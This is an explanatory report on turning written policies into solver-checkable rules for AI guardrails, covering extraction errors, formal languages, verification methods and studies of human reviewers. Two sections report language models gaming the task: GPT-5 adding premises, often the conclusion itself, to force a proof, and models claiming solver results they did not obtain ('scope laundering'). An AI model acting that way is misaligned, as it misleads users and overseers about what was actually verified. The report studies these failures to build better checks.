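A variable's description can also change the policy. AWS suggests setting *isFullTime* to true for people who work at least 40 hours a week and to false for those who work fewer. At a company where a full-time contract is 37.5 hours, this would classify most full-time employees who mention their hours as part-time, even though every formula would still be correct. People who know the policy therefore have to approve the descriptions along with the rules.

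That also applies to descriptions that software has improved. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a function that rewrites descriptions and datatypes to make ambiguous translations less frequent. The rewritten definition can be more precise and still differ from the company's.

### Exceptions and defaults

Written policies usually put the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages later, and readers understand that the exception wins. Rules in SMT-LIB have no order of precedence, because all of them have to be true at the same time. In the leave example, a new rule that made employees on probation ineligible contradicted Rule 1. The remedy is to write the exception into Rule 1 as well:

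`(=> (and full_time (>= months 12) (not on_probation)) eligible)`

An and colleagues met this problem when they formalized Ryanair's refund policy. The document begins with a broad rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section lists special circumstances, including denied boarding. The Policy Model Creator turned both passages into rules without connecting them, so a passenger denied boarding was both entitled and not entitled to a refund. Processing a document span by span probably makes this mistake more likely, because the exception may be in a different span from the rule it limits. Whoever prepares the document can reduce the risk by moving each exception next to its rule.

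The company also has to decide what happens to people whom no rule covers, such as the part-time employees in the leave example. If it intended that they get nothing, it can replace the "if ... then" with an equality, which makes *eligible* true exactly when the conditions hold:

`(= eligible (and full_time (>= months 12)))`

This is not enough to reject the claim that a part-time employee has 20 days. Rule 2 sets the number of days for eligible employees only, so the solver would still call the claim satisfiable. The policy model also needs a rule that gives everyone else zero days:

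`(=> (not eligible) (= leave_days 0))`

Closing the rules in this way can lead to false conclusions. If a separate union agreement gives some part-time employees paid leave, the solver will now "prove" that they have none. The owner of the policy should therefore confirm every "only" before it becomes a formula. The park policy's low-season formula leaves the fee undetermined for the rest of the year, so another rule has to set it to the full $50.

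Policies leave some facts unstated because they are obvious. Nothing in the leave rules prevents *leave_days* from being negative, so the solver could return a counterexample in which a part-time employee has minus five days of leave. AWS recommends adding limits such as `(>= leave_days 0)` to rule out meaningless cases. These limits are among the few rules that should have no condition. By contrast, a rule consisting only of `eligible` would make every employee eligible, and the solver would treat any statement to the contrary as impossible.

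### Questions only the owner can answer

Ryanair's policy states that passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours. An and colleagues could not tell whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight, because in other cases the policy requires that the passenger did not travel. They also could not tell what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. A language model or a programmer will choose an answer to such questions unless prevented, although neither has the authority to decide who gets a refund.

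AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* includes a prompt that instructs a language model to list ambiguities separately from the rules. For each rule, the model must also give a source passage, a confidence level, and a label showing whether the document states the rule or the model inferred it. The inferred rules deserve the closest reading because the policy may not contain a sentence that supports them.

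A useful entry in the list of ambiguities gives the sentence, its possible readings and a case where they give different results. The person responsible for Ryanair's policy could answer "Does a passenger who flew six hours late get a refund?" without knowing formal logic. The entry should then record the decision, who made it, and which rules depend on it. If a customer later disputes an answer, the company can show that someone responsible for the policy chose that reading.

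Until the owner decides, the formalizer can write only what both readings support. Here, the rule would cover passengers who were delayed by five hours and did not travel. If the chatbot promises a refund to someone who did travel, the solver can't prove the promise and returns "satisfiable" instead of "valid", which is the right result while the question is open.

Resolving these points and revising the rules took An and colleagues several person-hours for one customer policy. They regard this time as spread over all the checks a company runs later, although every change to the policy will require some of the work again.

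### Size, scope and arithmetic

According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, in mid-2026 the service accepted only US English documents of up to 5 MB and 50,000 characters. An and colleagues count 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a page. At roughly four characters per token, 50,000 characters are about 25 pages, so their 274-page document would need about eleven uploads.

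A company can upload a document in sections and still have a single policy model, because the service can merge each new section into an existing model. If the company does this through its own software, it has to send the complete existing model with each new section. Otherwise the new rules replace the old ones.

AWS advises customers to begin with one section, such as parental leave, test it, and add the others one at a time, so that they know which section to look at when something goes wrong. It also recommends separate policies for separate subjects, such as human resources and finance. Smaller policies have fewer variables to mix up during translation, and the checks run faster.

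A larger policy is useful because it keeps connected rules together. If the leave rules are in one policy and the probation rules in another, the solver that checks a claim about leave doesn't have the probation rules, and it may approve leave for someone who can't have it. AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningPolicyConfig*, a reference page for programmers, also lists a maximum of two policies per guardrail. A company with a dozen small policies would need several guardrails and a way to send each question to the right one. It is therefore better to divide a handbook where the rules stop affecting each other than to aim for a particular length.

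Arithmetic also limits which rules can be checked. A formula is linear if it multiplies variables only by fixed numbers, as in 0.75 times *baseFee*, and non-linear if it multiplies one variable by another. Solvers can reliably handle linear arithmetic, but no method can settle every question about products of whole-number variables. AWS warns that its service may time out or stop without an answer on non-linear rules, such as those with exponents or irrational numbers. The Policy Model Creator uses a subset of SMT-LIB that allows non-linear formulas, so it can write a rule that looks fine but is too hard to check.

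Many of these rules can be rewritten in linear form. In the park policy, the discount for seniors is either 40% or 25%, so two rules with fixed numbers can replace one that multiplies *admissionFee* by a variable *discountRate*. Seniors without credits pay 0.6 times the fee plus $10, and seniors who use credits pay 0.75 times the fee plus $10. Compound interest can't be rewritten this way, so for a loan policy, ordinary software can calculate the interest first and give the solver the result, much as VeriFin looks up its figures before Z3 compares them.

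### Lawyers and programmers writing rules together

Having a language model draft the rules saves labor, but someone still has to find the rules that don't match the policy. A company or public agency can instead have people write the rules directly in a formal language that suits the source text. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for laws that define calculations, such as those for income tax and family benefits.

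Their main example is Section 121 of the US tax code. Under its opening paragraph, people who sell their home pay no tax on the gain if they owned it and lived there for at least two of the previous five years. A later paragraph caps the untaxed gain at $250,000. The next one raises the cap to $500,000 for some married couples, and another cancels the exemption for anyone who used it within the previous two years. To write the opening rule in SMT-LIB, someone has to find all the later paragraphs that limit it and combine them into one set of conditions.

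In Catala, each paragraph gets its own piece of code, in the order of the statute, and a later piece can override an earlier one. This works because Catala uses default logic. A default has the form

*a* : *b* / *c*,

which means that if *a* is true and *b* is consistent with everything known, then *c* follows. In Section 121, *a* would be the two years of residence, *b* the absence of another recent sale, and *c* the exemption. Learning about another sale withdraws the conclusion. In the logic of an SMT solver, a new fact or rule can never withdraw a conclusion, which is why an unconnected exception leads to a contradiction there.

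A lawyer and a programmer work through the text together, starting by listing what is implicit in the statute, such as the two spouses and the periods when each lived in the house. Lawyers who helped design Catala preferred long, explicit keywords to the compact symbols programmers like. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the government's official implementation of French family benefits while formalizing the rules.

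They also describe what can happen when the two professions work apart. The pay of French soldiers depends on 174 bonuses. Three attempts to modernize the payroll software failed, and some families received a paycheck of three cents. The attempts failed because the contractors had no connection to the people who knew the military statutes.

Catala greatly reduces the risk of losing an exception between one section and the next, and a lawyer is present when an ambiguity comes up. However, every paragraph takes the time of two skilled people, one of whom must know an unusual language. That effort is easily justified for a tax law that affects millions of households, but it may not be for a leave policy that changes every year.

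A Catala program also needs a complete set of facts to calculate a result, so it is not a guardrail for a chatbot, which often answers people who have given only some of the facts about themselves. To test whether an answer holds for everyone who fits the known facts, a company would still have to translate the rules into a form a solver can use.

### Writing in restricted English

Authors can also write in English with strict limits on their sentences. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, is free NASA software for stating what a machine must do. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) explains that authors enter their requirements in a restricted language called FRETISH because formal notation is unintuitive and ordinary English is ambiguous.

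A FRETISH sentence has a fixed set of fields, which *Plenty to FRET About* (2026) lists as scope, condition, component, "shall", probability, timing and response. Only the component, "shall" and the response are required. A requirement for a pump might read "When *pressure_high*, the pump shall within 2 seconds satisfy *valve_open*". FRET turns each sentence into formulas by fixed rules, without a language model, so the same sentence always produces the same formulas. The original requirement stays in a comments field beside the FRETISH sentence.

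This prevents the translation from dropping "full time" or confusing `>` with `>=`, but authors can still misunderstand their own sentences. For example, they may be unsure whether the requirement for the pump applies only when the pressure first becomes high or for as long as it stays high. FRET helps authors answer such questions with written explanations, diagrams and a simulator. It can also test whether any machine could meet all the requirements at once.

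Authors have to do the rewriting themselves. *FRETting about Requirements* (2021) describes a project to formalize the requirements for an aircraft engine controller, which was slow because the requirements contained contradictions and ambiguities. Much of the missing detail came from discussions with the industrial partner instead of existing documents, so software that extracts rules from the document alone would have missed it. The partner considered the new sentences "much more clear" and valued the method because it made people think about what the originals meant.

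*A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) reports that neither the engineers nor the specialists in formal methods faced "a steep learning curve". Those engineers wrote technical requirements for a living, so human resources staff might find FRETISH harder. FRET is also a poor fit for most office policies, because much of it deals with the order and timing of events. Fixed sentence patterns would suit a leave policy well, but they would need to be simpler than FRET's.

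A company that uses ARc can adopt part of this approach. AWS suggests rewriting a difficult document as numbered "if ... then" sentences before uploading it, with a language model's help if necessary. It warns that the language model may invent rules, misread conditions or drop exceptions. If the policy's owner writes the sentences, or compares each one with the original, the Policy Model Creator has much less to interpret. A language model still translates the sentences into formulas, so ARc can't guarantee, as FRET does, that each formula follows from its sentence by fixed rules. But the company gets a plain text that its staff can correct and that it can publish as the policy.

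## Errors in extracted rules and how to detect them automatically

A solver applies incorrect rules the same way it applies correct ones, so errors in the policy model trigger no warning. Most extraction errors fall into a few types, each of which affects verdicts differently.

### The common errors and their effects

| Error | Example | Wrong verdict | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted boundary | A discount for visitors "over 65" becomes a rule for *age* ≥ 65 | "Valid" for a discount promised to a visitor aged exactly 65 | Only in cases at the limit |
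| Reversed condition | Rule 1 becomes "if *eligible*, then *full_time* and *months* ≥ 12" | "Satisfiable" for the 20 days of an employee who qualifies; "valid" for telling part-timers that they are ineligible | Correct answers about ordinary cases fail |
| Lost condition | Rule 1 loses "full time" | "Valid" for 20 days promised to a part-timer | Only in cases that lack the condition |
| Lost exception | Rule 1 loses "except during probation" | "Valid" for 20 days promised to someone on probation | Only in cases that the exception covers |
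| Split concept | The rule uses *tenureMonths*, but the translated answer uses *monthsOfService* | "Satisfiable" for a correct answer | A counterexample gives one person two lengths of service |
| Contradictory rules | One rule makes an employee eligible and another makes her ineligible | "Valid" for any answer about her, if the system doesn't test for contradictions first | The solver can prove a claim and also its negation |
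| Missing assumption | No rule connects working 40 hours a week with *full_time* | "Satisfiable" for a correct answer | A counterexample describes an impossible situation |
| Invented rule | The policy is silent on part-timers, but a rule gives them ten days | "Valid" for ten days promised to a part-timer | No sentence in the policy supports the rule |

Some of these errors stop the rules from proving correct answers, so the guardrail withholds approval. Staff will usually notice because they have to deal with the withheld answers. Other errors let the rules prove wrong answers. These are more dangerous because a wrong approval looks the same as a right one until, for example, an employee applies for leave that she doesn't have. Using the wrong comparison operator can cause either kind of error. Writing *age* ≥ 65 for "over 65" grants a discount to 65-year-olds who shouldn't get it, while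 writing *months* > 12 for "at least twelve months" withholds approval from an employee who qualifies with exactly twelve.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts errors in extracted rules into mistranslation, fabrication, omission and contradiction. The list draws partly on an earlier analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students, so people make many of the same mistakes. Formulas that a specialist writes by hand still need checking.

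### Formulas that compile but mean something else

Developers of extraction software often report how many of the extracted formulas compile, meaning that another program can read them without an error. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) shows that this guarantees little. In the first run of a system that translated mathematical articles into Lean, all five output files were empty, and an empty file compiles. Its developers then required every file to contain a definition, and the system defined "congruent number", a term from number theory, as "true". After they tightened the requirement again, the file had a correct definition but no theorem.

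Better systems make subtler mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tests several of them on 227 mathematical statements. The best one produced 198 formalizations that compiled, but only 131 met the criterion for having the right meaning, so about a third were wrong. One formalization of a statement about a matrix group left out the requirement that every matrix in the group has an inverse, which mathematicians take for granted.

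Language models have made these errors since they were first used for this work. In 2022, Wu and colleagues found that a strong model of the time translated 38 of 150 randomly picked statements perfectly, according to *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, 2026). That model is now obsolete, and the statements and criteria differ too much for a comparison with today's rates.

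Large libraries of definitions exist for mathematics, but not for a company's policy. Kim and colleagues studied a situation closer to the policy case, in which the model has to define its own terms for each problem. They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from FOLIO and 100 from a similar collection called Multi-LogiEval. The models had to translate the premises and the conclusion into Lean and prove the conclusion or its negation, or report that they could do neither.

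Kim and colleagues tested whether the models would cheat by writing false premises that made a proof possible. They found no systematic cheating when a model did the whole task in one pass, and between 87% and 99% of the output compiled. The models usually reported failure, even when the prompt specified which answer to prove and included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. When the models could choose which answer to prove and gave a definite one, they were right 94% to 98% of the time.

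The results were worse when the researchers split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the formulas, then received them back with instructions to prove the conclusion without changing them. Only 70% to 91% of the definite answers were correct. GPT-5 added premises in 107 runs, usually after a first attempt at a proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 runs that the researchers classified, the added premise was the conclusion itself. Software can easily detect added premises by comparing the formulas before and after the proof, and a guardrail can prevent them by keeping the approved rules where the language model can't change them.

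DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas. It made its mistakes in the first stage, where they are much harder to find. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A careful translation needs a rule connecting the place with the event. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it already mentioned the last summer Olympics, which made the premise and the conclusion the same formula. The proof was valid and the final answer was correct, and the language model used as judge did not detect the mistranslation.

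### Contracts and unstated assumptions

Contracts resemble company policies more closely than logic problems do, and they leave much more unsaid. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) measured how much these omissions matter using ContractNLI, a dataset drawn from 607 real non-disclosure agreements. Each example pairs a passage from an agreement with a statement, and is labelled according to whether the passage entails the statement, contradicts it or is neutral.

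The original labels reflect how people ordinarily interpret a contract. Wang and colleagues replaced them with labels based on the test a solver applies, so "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral" correspond to a guardrail's "valid", "invalid" and "satisfiable".

The paper gives the number of re-annotated examples as 400, but the new labels in its table add up to 500, so 500 is the better base for the following counts. The label changed in 109 examples:

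| Original label | New label | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 71 |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 18 |
| Neutral | Entailment | 14 |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 4 |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 1 |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 1 |

If the table is right, 210 examples originally had the label "entailment", and a third of them lost it because the conclusion needed an assumption that the passage doesn't state. For example, one agreement allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The conclusion is that the recipient may not use it for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which it might not.

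Other decisions are more debatable. One passage covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". Wang and colleagues decided that this doesn't entail that the information may include things said aloud, because that inference requires assuming that speaking is a form of disclosure. Few lawyers would question that assumption. A company that applied such a strict standard to its own policy would see many sensible answers labelled "satisfiable".

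Even annotators trained in formal reasoning found it hard to tell entailed statements from neutral ones. The two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.627. Most disagreements were about this distinction, and a logician settled them. Because the labels are this uncertain, a difference of a few percentage points between systems is little evidence that one is better.

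The researchers also rewrote some of the neutral statements so they no longer needed the missing assumption, which brought the dataset to 610 examples. The accuracy figures below almost certainly refer to all 610. A program that always answered "neutral" would be right on 295 of them, or 48%, which is the baseline the paper gives.

Five language models classified the examples in several ways. They read the text and chose a label directly, or they translated it into first-order logic and then chose a label from the formulas. In a further test, Z3 decided the label from the same formulas:

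| Model | Model reads the text | Model reads the formulas | Z3 decides | Unusable solver code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

In every row, Z3 was less accurate than the model reading the formulas. Part of the gap comes from coding failures rather than logic, because code that still failed after three rounds of repair counted as an error. Excluding unusable code, Z3's accuracy on DeepSeek's formulas was about 59%. Its reported accuracy on Claude's formulas is also doubtful, because it conflicts with the paper's own error breakdown. Those errors add up to only 12%, which would mean an accuracy of 88%, higher than Claude's own.

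### Why the more accurate method was not more faithful

Suppose a statement follows from a contract, but the translation into logic leaves out a necessary step. Z3 returns "neutral", which is correct for those formulas but doesn't match the label, "entailment". A language model given the same formulas fills the gap from general knowledge and answers "entailment", which is marked correct even though it doesn't follow from the incomplete formulas.

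The prompt required the models to get their answer by running the solver, but they often reported "entailment" or "contradiction" as though they had run it, when the code actually gave "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". They found it in every model, from 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the unusable inputs. The opposite failure, in which the solver correctly found an entailment or contradiction but the model missed a constraint in the formulas, was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%.

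The translations also contained assumptions that nobody had agreed to. One agreement required each party to return all materials on request, and the statement to be checked was that the recipient may keep some of the information. The language model added rules about permissions and about obligations that survive the end of the agreement, none of which were in the passage. Z3 will use these added rules in a proof just as it uses rules that come from the agreement.

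A company that only wants the most likely answer could reasonably prefer the higher score. But if it tells users that a solver has verified an answer, its own software has to run the solver and record the output, because a language model's report that the solver ran is not evidence that it did.

Disagreements between the model and the solver can also reveal gaps in the rules. When the model confidently answers "entailment" and the solver returns "neutral", the rules may lack an assumption that every reader of the policy makes. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its result, so that a lawyer can accept or reject them, but they have not yet tested this.

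### Linting and other tests of the rules alone

Software can find some errors from the rules alone, without checking the policy. In programming, linting is a quick search of code for suspicious patterns. A linter for policy models can look for variables that no rule uses, pairs of variables with nearly identical descriptions, and rules without a condition. An unused variable called *on_probation*, for example, suggests that the extraction created a variable for the probation exception but left the exception out of the rules. Nearly identical descriptions may mean that the extraction split one concept into two variables.

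*VeriTrans* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes checks of this kind in a system that translates written requirements into formulas over true-or-false variables. Software tests whether each formula is well formed, whether it covers the expected symbols, and whether any part is a tautology, a formula that is true in every situation and therefore excludes nothing. Linting takes almost no computation, but it can't detect a rule that looks normal but has the wrong meaning, such as *months* > 12.

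A solver can also check the rules for contradictions. Testing only whether all the rules can be true together misses contradictions that affect only some people. For example, Rule 1 conflicts with the rule that employees on probation are ineligible, but the solver reports no problem because both rules hold for anyone who isn't on probation. To find the conflict, the software has to add the conditions of both rules at once (full time, at least twelve months of service, and on probation). The solver then finds that no assignment satisfies the rules and these conditions together.

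The software has to repeat this for every pair of rules that could conflict. An and colleagues extracted 1,467 rules from a 274-page document, which makes more than a million pairs. Testing only pairs whose conclusions concern the same variable would reduce the number considerably, but it could miss conflicts that arise through a chain of several rules.

A conflict of this kind isn't always a mistake. If probation at the company always ends after six months, nobody with a year of service can be on probation, so the two rules never apply to the same person. The solver can't account for this limit unless another rule states it, so someone has to decide whether to add an exception or the missing fact.

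A vacuity test looks for rules that can never apply. Suppose that a park offers a discount to visitors "under 18 or over 65", and the extraction writes "and" instead of "or":

`(=> (and (< age 18) (> age 65)) discount)`

A rule that applies only to people who are both under 18 and over 65 has no effect, because nobody meets its condition and so nothing can violate it. To detect such a rule, the software adds the rule's condition to the policy model and uses the solver to look for an assignment that satisfies both. If there is none, the rule is vacuous.

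A related test finds redundant rules. The software replaces one rule with its negation and checks whether all the rules can still be true together. If they can't, the other rules already imply the original rule. This redundancy can reveal that another rule has lost a condition. Suppose the leave policy also makes part-time employees eligible after 24 months. If Rule 1 has lost "full time", it covers everyone with twelve months of service, which makes the rule for part-time employees redundant. A policy's author is unlikely to have written a rule that adds nothing, so the result is a good reason to reread both rules.

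Contradiction tests can find errors even in material that people have examined closely. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, the models sometimes proved both a conclusion and its negation. Seven of the FOLIO problems turned out on inspection to have contradictory premises, although experts had written the problems and the researchers used a revised version of the dataset.

However, consistent rules can still be wrong. A rule set that omits the exception for probation will pass the contradiction test, while a more complete one that includes the exception but doesn't connect it to Rule 1 will fail.

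### Translating back into English

A test must use the original text to find errors of meaning. A common approach is to have a language model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the policy.

VeriTrans makes the comparison with a score that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. Liu and colleagues tested it on 2,100 specifications and accepted those that scored at least 75%. This kept about 68% of them, of which about 94% were correct. Without the filter, 94.46% were correct, so the filter discarded about a third of the specifications without improving accuracy. Counting shared words is a poor way to compare rules, since "over 65" and "65 or over" get nearly identical scores. The correctness figure is also generous, because a specification counts as correct if the solver reaches the right result on whether it is satisfiable, which can happen by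 luck when the formula is wrong.

A stricter method compares formulas instead of sentences. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, proceed in these steps:

1. A language model translates a rule into a formula.
2. In a separate call, it translates the formula into English without access to the original rule.
3. In another call, it translates that English sentence into a second formula.
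4. Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

When a rule fails, a language model checks both sentences and both formulas to find which of the three translations went wrong. The system repairs that translation, redoes any later ones and tests the rule again, up to three times. All the formulas use a fixed vocabulary of close to 200 terms, so that differences in naming don't count as differences in meaning.

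Amrollahi and colleagues applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed on the first attempt, depending on the model and the field of law. After repair, 79% to 86% passed. GPT-5.2 usually attributed failures to the first translation, mainly because it was prompted to check that one first. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the failures instead, the pass rates for GPT-5.2's rules rose to 91% and 95%.

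A higher pass rate means only that more formulas agree with each other, because the original rule is not used after the first step. For example, if the first translation of Rule 1 drops "full time", the formula becomes "if *months* ≥ 12, then *eligible*", and the English version becomes "Employees with at least twelve months of service are eligible." Translating this sentence correctly gives the same formula again, so the rule passes. Improving the second and third translations therefore makes a mistake in the first more likely to pass the check.

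The researchers therefore used a separate language model to compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. They counted a rule as having drifted if this model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. Rules that failed the equivalence test had drifted about twice as often as rules that passed, so the test is somewhat informative. But because far more rules passed than failed, about 57 of the roughly 80 drifted rules across the four main runs had passed, as calculated from the published rates. The drift figures are rough because the comparison model is fairly small and tends to be misled by shared wording.

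The test is better at finding rules that are hard to translate consistently. Twenty-six rules still failed after every kind of repair, and they had certain features in common:

- The vocabulary lacked a necessary term, so the two translations used different substitutes.
- The condition combined several parts with "and" and "or".
- The rule suspended a duty in some circumstances, and the English version turned the exception into a positive statement, which the next translation then reversed.
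- A numerical limit depended on something else, and the dependence disappeared.

Policies contain many exceptions and limits that vary with the season or length of service. A failed test is a good reason for a person to review such a rule, although the first formula may be right and a later translation wrong. Guardrails use a related method when they run a check, comparing several independent translations of a chatbot's answer.

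*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) warns that translating back is not always a reliable guide to correctness, and describes a more systematic comparison with the original text. The check goes through the clauses in both directions, looking for parts of the original that the formula doesn't cover and parts of the formula that the original doesn't support. This could catch the missing "full time", because nothing in the formula matches those words. But a language model does the matching, so the result is again a judgment.

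### Comparing a formula with a grammar

A test that doesn't use a language model to reach its verdict needs another way to determine what a sentence means. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules about English that linguists wrote by hand.

Suppose a policy contains the sentence "Every student saw a teacher", and a language model has translated it into logic. FOL-Proof gives the sentence, without the model's formula, to a parser that produces every structure the grammar allows. A program then converts these structures into formulas by fixed rules. This sentence has two readings, because each student may have seen a different teacher or all of them may have seen the same one. Once the names in the formulas have been matched, Z3 tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to either reading.

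FOL-Proof certifies a translation if it matches one of the grammar's readings of the sentence. It rejects the translation only if it has searched all the readings it can handle and found no match. If the search is incomplete or the solver runs out of time, it abstains. The grammar's readings do not depend on the language model's translation, so a condition the model drops doesn't disappear from both sides of the comparison, as it can when a model translates the logic back into natural language.

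Clark and Katz took correct formulas and planted a single error in each copy, for example by reversing a condition, deleting part of one or adding a "not". They used sentences from ProofWriter, from a similar collection called PrOntoQA, and from LongFaithCheck, their own collection of longer sentences. The table gives the share of wrong formulas that each method rejected, followed by the share of correct formulas that it accepted:

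| Method | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| One model judge (Qwen) | 97.8% / 80.1% | 98.4% / 94.6% | 49.9% / 98.8% |
| Majority of three model judges | 61.1% / 99.4% | 64.9% / 97.1% | 26.8% / 99.9% |
| Translating back and testing equivalence | 22.0% / 90.3% | 16.0% / 94.2% | 98.8% / 0.9% |
| Clause-by-clause comparison (Qwen) | 86.3% / 53.0% | 97.6% / 97.7% | 68.4% / 59.1% |

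Translating the formulas into English and back caught only 22% and 16% of the planted errors on the two easier collections. One would expect this if the models mostly translated the wrong formulas faithfully in both directions. On the longer sentences, the method rejected nearly every formula, right or wrong, probably because the models could no longer reproduce formulas that long.

Clark and Katz adapted the other methods from their original designs, and these versions ran on language models with only a few billion parameters. Current large models would probably do better, so the table doesn't show how FOL-Proof compares with the best judge a company could use today.

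FOL-Proof's scores in the table need context because the correct ProofWriter formulas had apparently passed certification before the test began. When Clark and Katz ran FOL-Proof on all the correct translations in their ProofWriter material, it accepted 78% and abstained on the rest.

Abstentions add up quickly when an answer depends on several sentences. In another experiment, a program answered reasoning questions only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. All its answers were right, but it left unanswered 75% of the questions from ProofWriter, 43% from PrOntoQA and 30% from a third collection, RuleTaker.

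FOL-Proof agreed with the reference answers on 99.7% of 3,000 language model translations of the longer sentences. It passed ten translations that should have failed according to the reference answers. Five reflected a real ambiguity, as in the student and teacher example. The other five came from sentences of the form "Some A is not P", which the grammar also allows to mean that no A is P. FOL-Proof could therefore certify "no employees are eligible" as a translation of "some employees are not eligible", a reading that a person would immediately reject.

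The system can return its findings to the language model for repair. Just asking the model to try again fixed 4.8% of 500 rejected translations. Giving it a short diagnosis fixed 22.8%, and showing it the grammar's formulas fixed 62.6%. However, a model that sees the formulas can copy the one it is supposed to match, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the translation is right.

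The largest obstacle to using FOL-Proof for company policies is that the logic it supports has no arithmetic, so it can't distinguish "over 65" from "65 or over" or check a rule about twelve months of service. Its conversion rules cover only a limited part of English, and each new field requires its own settings for names and conventions. Policies also contain many long sentences, which can have thousands of possible structures. At present, a company could use this approach for little more than short rules about categories of people.

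### Errors that involve more than one sentence

FOL-Proof examines one sentence at a time, and Amrollahi and colleagues translate each legal rule as if it were self-contained, though they acknowledge that rules with many cross-references probably need translating together. Suppose page 3 of a handbook grants leave after twelve months of service, and page 40 states that months on unpaid sabbatical don't count as service. If the extraction skips page 40, the remaining rules are still consistent, and the rule from page 3 still translates back accurately. That rule also passes the grammar check, because its formula expresses what the sentence on page 3 means.

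If the extraction records which passage each rule came from, a simple program can list the passages that no rule cites. Someone then checks whether these contain only greetings and background or a condition that the software overlooked. This catches the missing sabbatical rule, but not a rule that was extracted but not connected with page 3. Finding that error takes a concrete case, such as an employee who has been at the company for fourteen months and spent four of them on sabbatical. Software can generate such cases from the rules, but a person who knows how much leave the employee should get has to supply the right answer.

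## How well people understand formal rules when they read them

Automatic tests can't determine whether a rule matches what the company meant, so a person has to read the rule and either approve it or send it back. This review protects users only if the reader notices when a rule is wrong. Few researchers have measured how often readers notice, and the results are discouraging.

### A game of capture the flag

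In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defense research center, tested 62 adults on rules written in signal temporal logic. This is a notation for stating what must be true at particular times or throughout a period, and robotics researchers use it to limit where a robot may go and when. The participants came from the general public and formal methods research groups, and 13 counted as familiar with formal methods.

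Each question showed a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification, a set of rules that restricted the blue team's moves. A specification was valid if every plan that followed it won the game, which meant reaching the flag and carrying it home while avoiding the red players. Participants chose among three answers: valid, invalid because no plan could follow the specification, or invalid because a plan could follow it and still lose. Someone who reviews a policy model faces a similar question, because a rule can give the right result for most employees and still allow a wrong result for others.

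After an introduction to the notation and some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Some cases showed the specification as raw formulas, some as English text with the conditions on separate, indented lines, and some as a decision tree. Siu and colleagues paid participants $5 for taking part, 67 cents for each correct answer and $25 more for the best score.

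On average they got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would give about 50%.

### Readers who approve too much

Participants usually judged valid specifications correctly, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias. They suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, although the task required checking that no plan could lose.

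A policy reviewer can easily do the same with the version of Rule 1 that omits "full time". The reviewer thinks of a typical colleague, who works full time and joined three years ago. The faulty rule correctly makes her eligible, and nothing in it reminds the reviewer to consider part-timers, so the reviewer approves it.

Participants rated how confident they were in each answer, and their ratings were only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher when they were right. This difference was statistically detectable but too small for confidence to be useful in spotting wrong answers. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. Familiarity was associated with better scores, but the correlation was weak (0.28) and scores within this group varied widely. A company that asks a specialist to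 review its rules should therefore not treat the specialist's confidence as evidence that the specialist is right.

The three formats made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants still tended to prefer the English text, and several wrote that it helped to have the symbols' meaning spelled out. If a company asks its reviewers which format is clearest, their answers may therefore have little to do with how many errors they find. Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty, since the English text explained them but kept the formula's structure and left readers to work out its consequences. More carefully written English might still help.

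In a follow-up from the same laboratory, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues compared participants who judged a specification directly with participants who first steered a player through the grid to explore what it allowed. Some of those who explored also received automatic feedback on their routes. Neither form of exploration made a significant difference to accuracy, which averaged 65%. This was higher than in the first experiment, but the game had changed, so the increase doesn't show that readers had become better.

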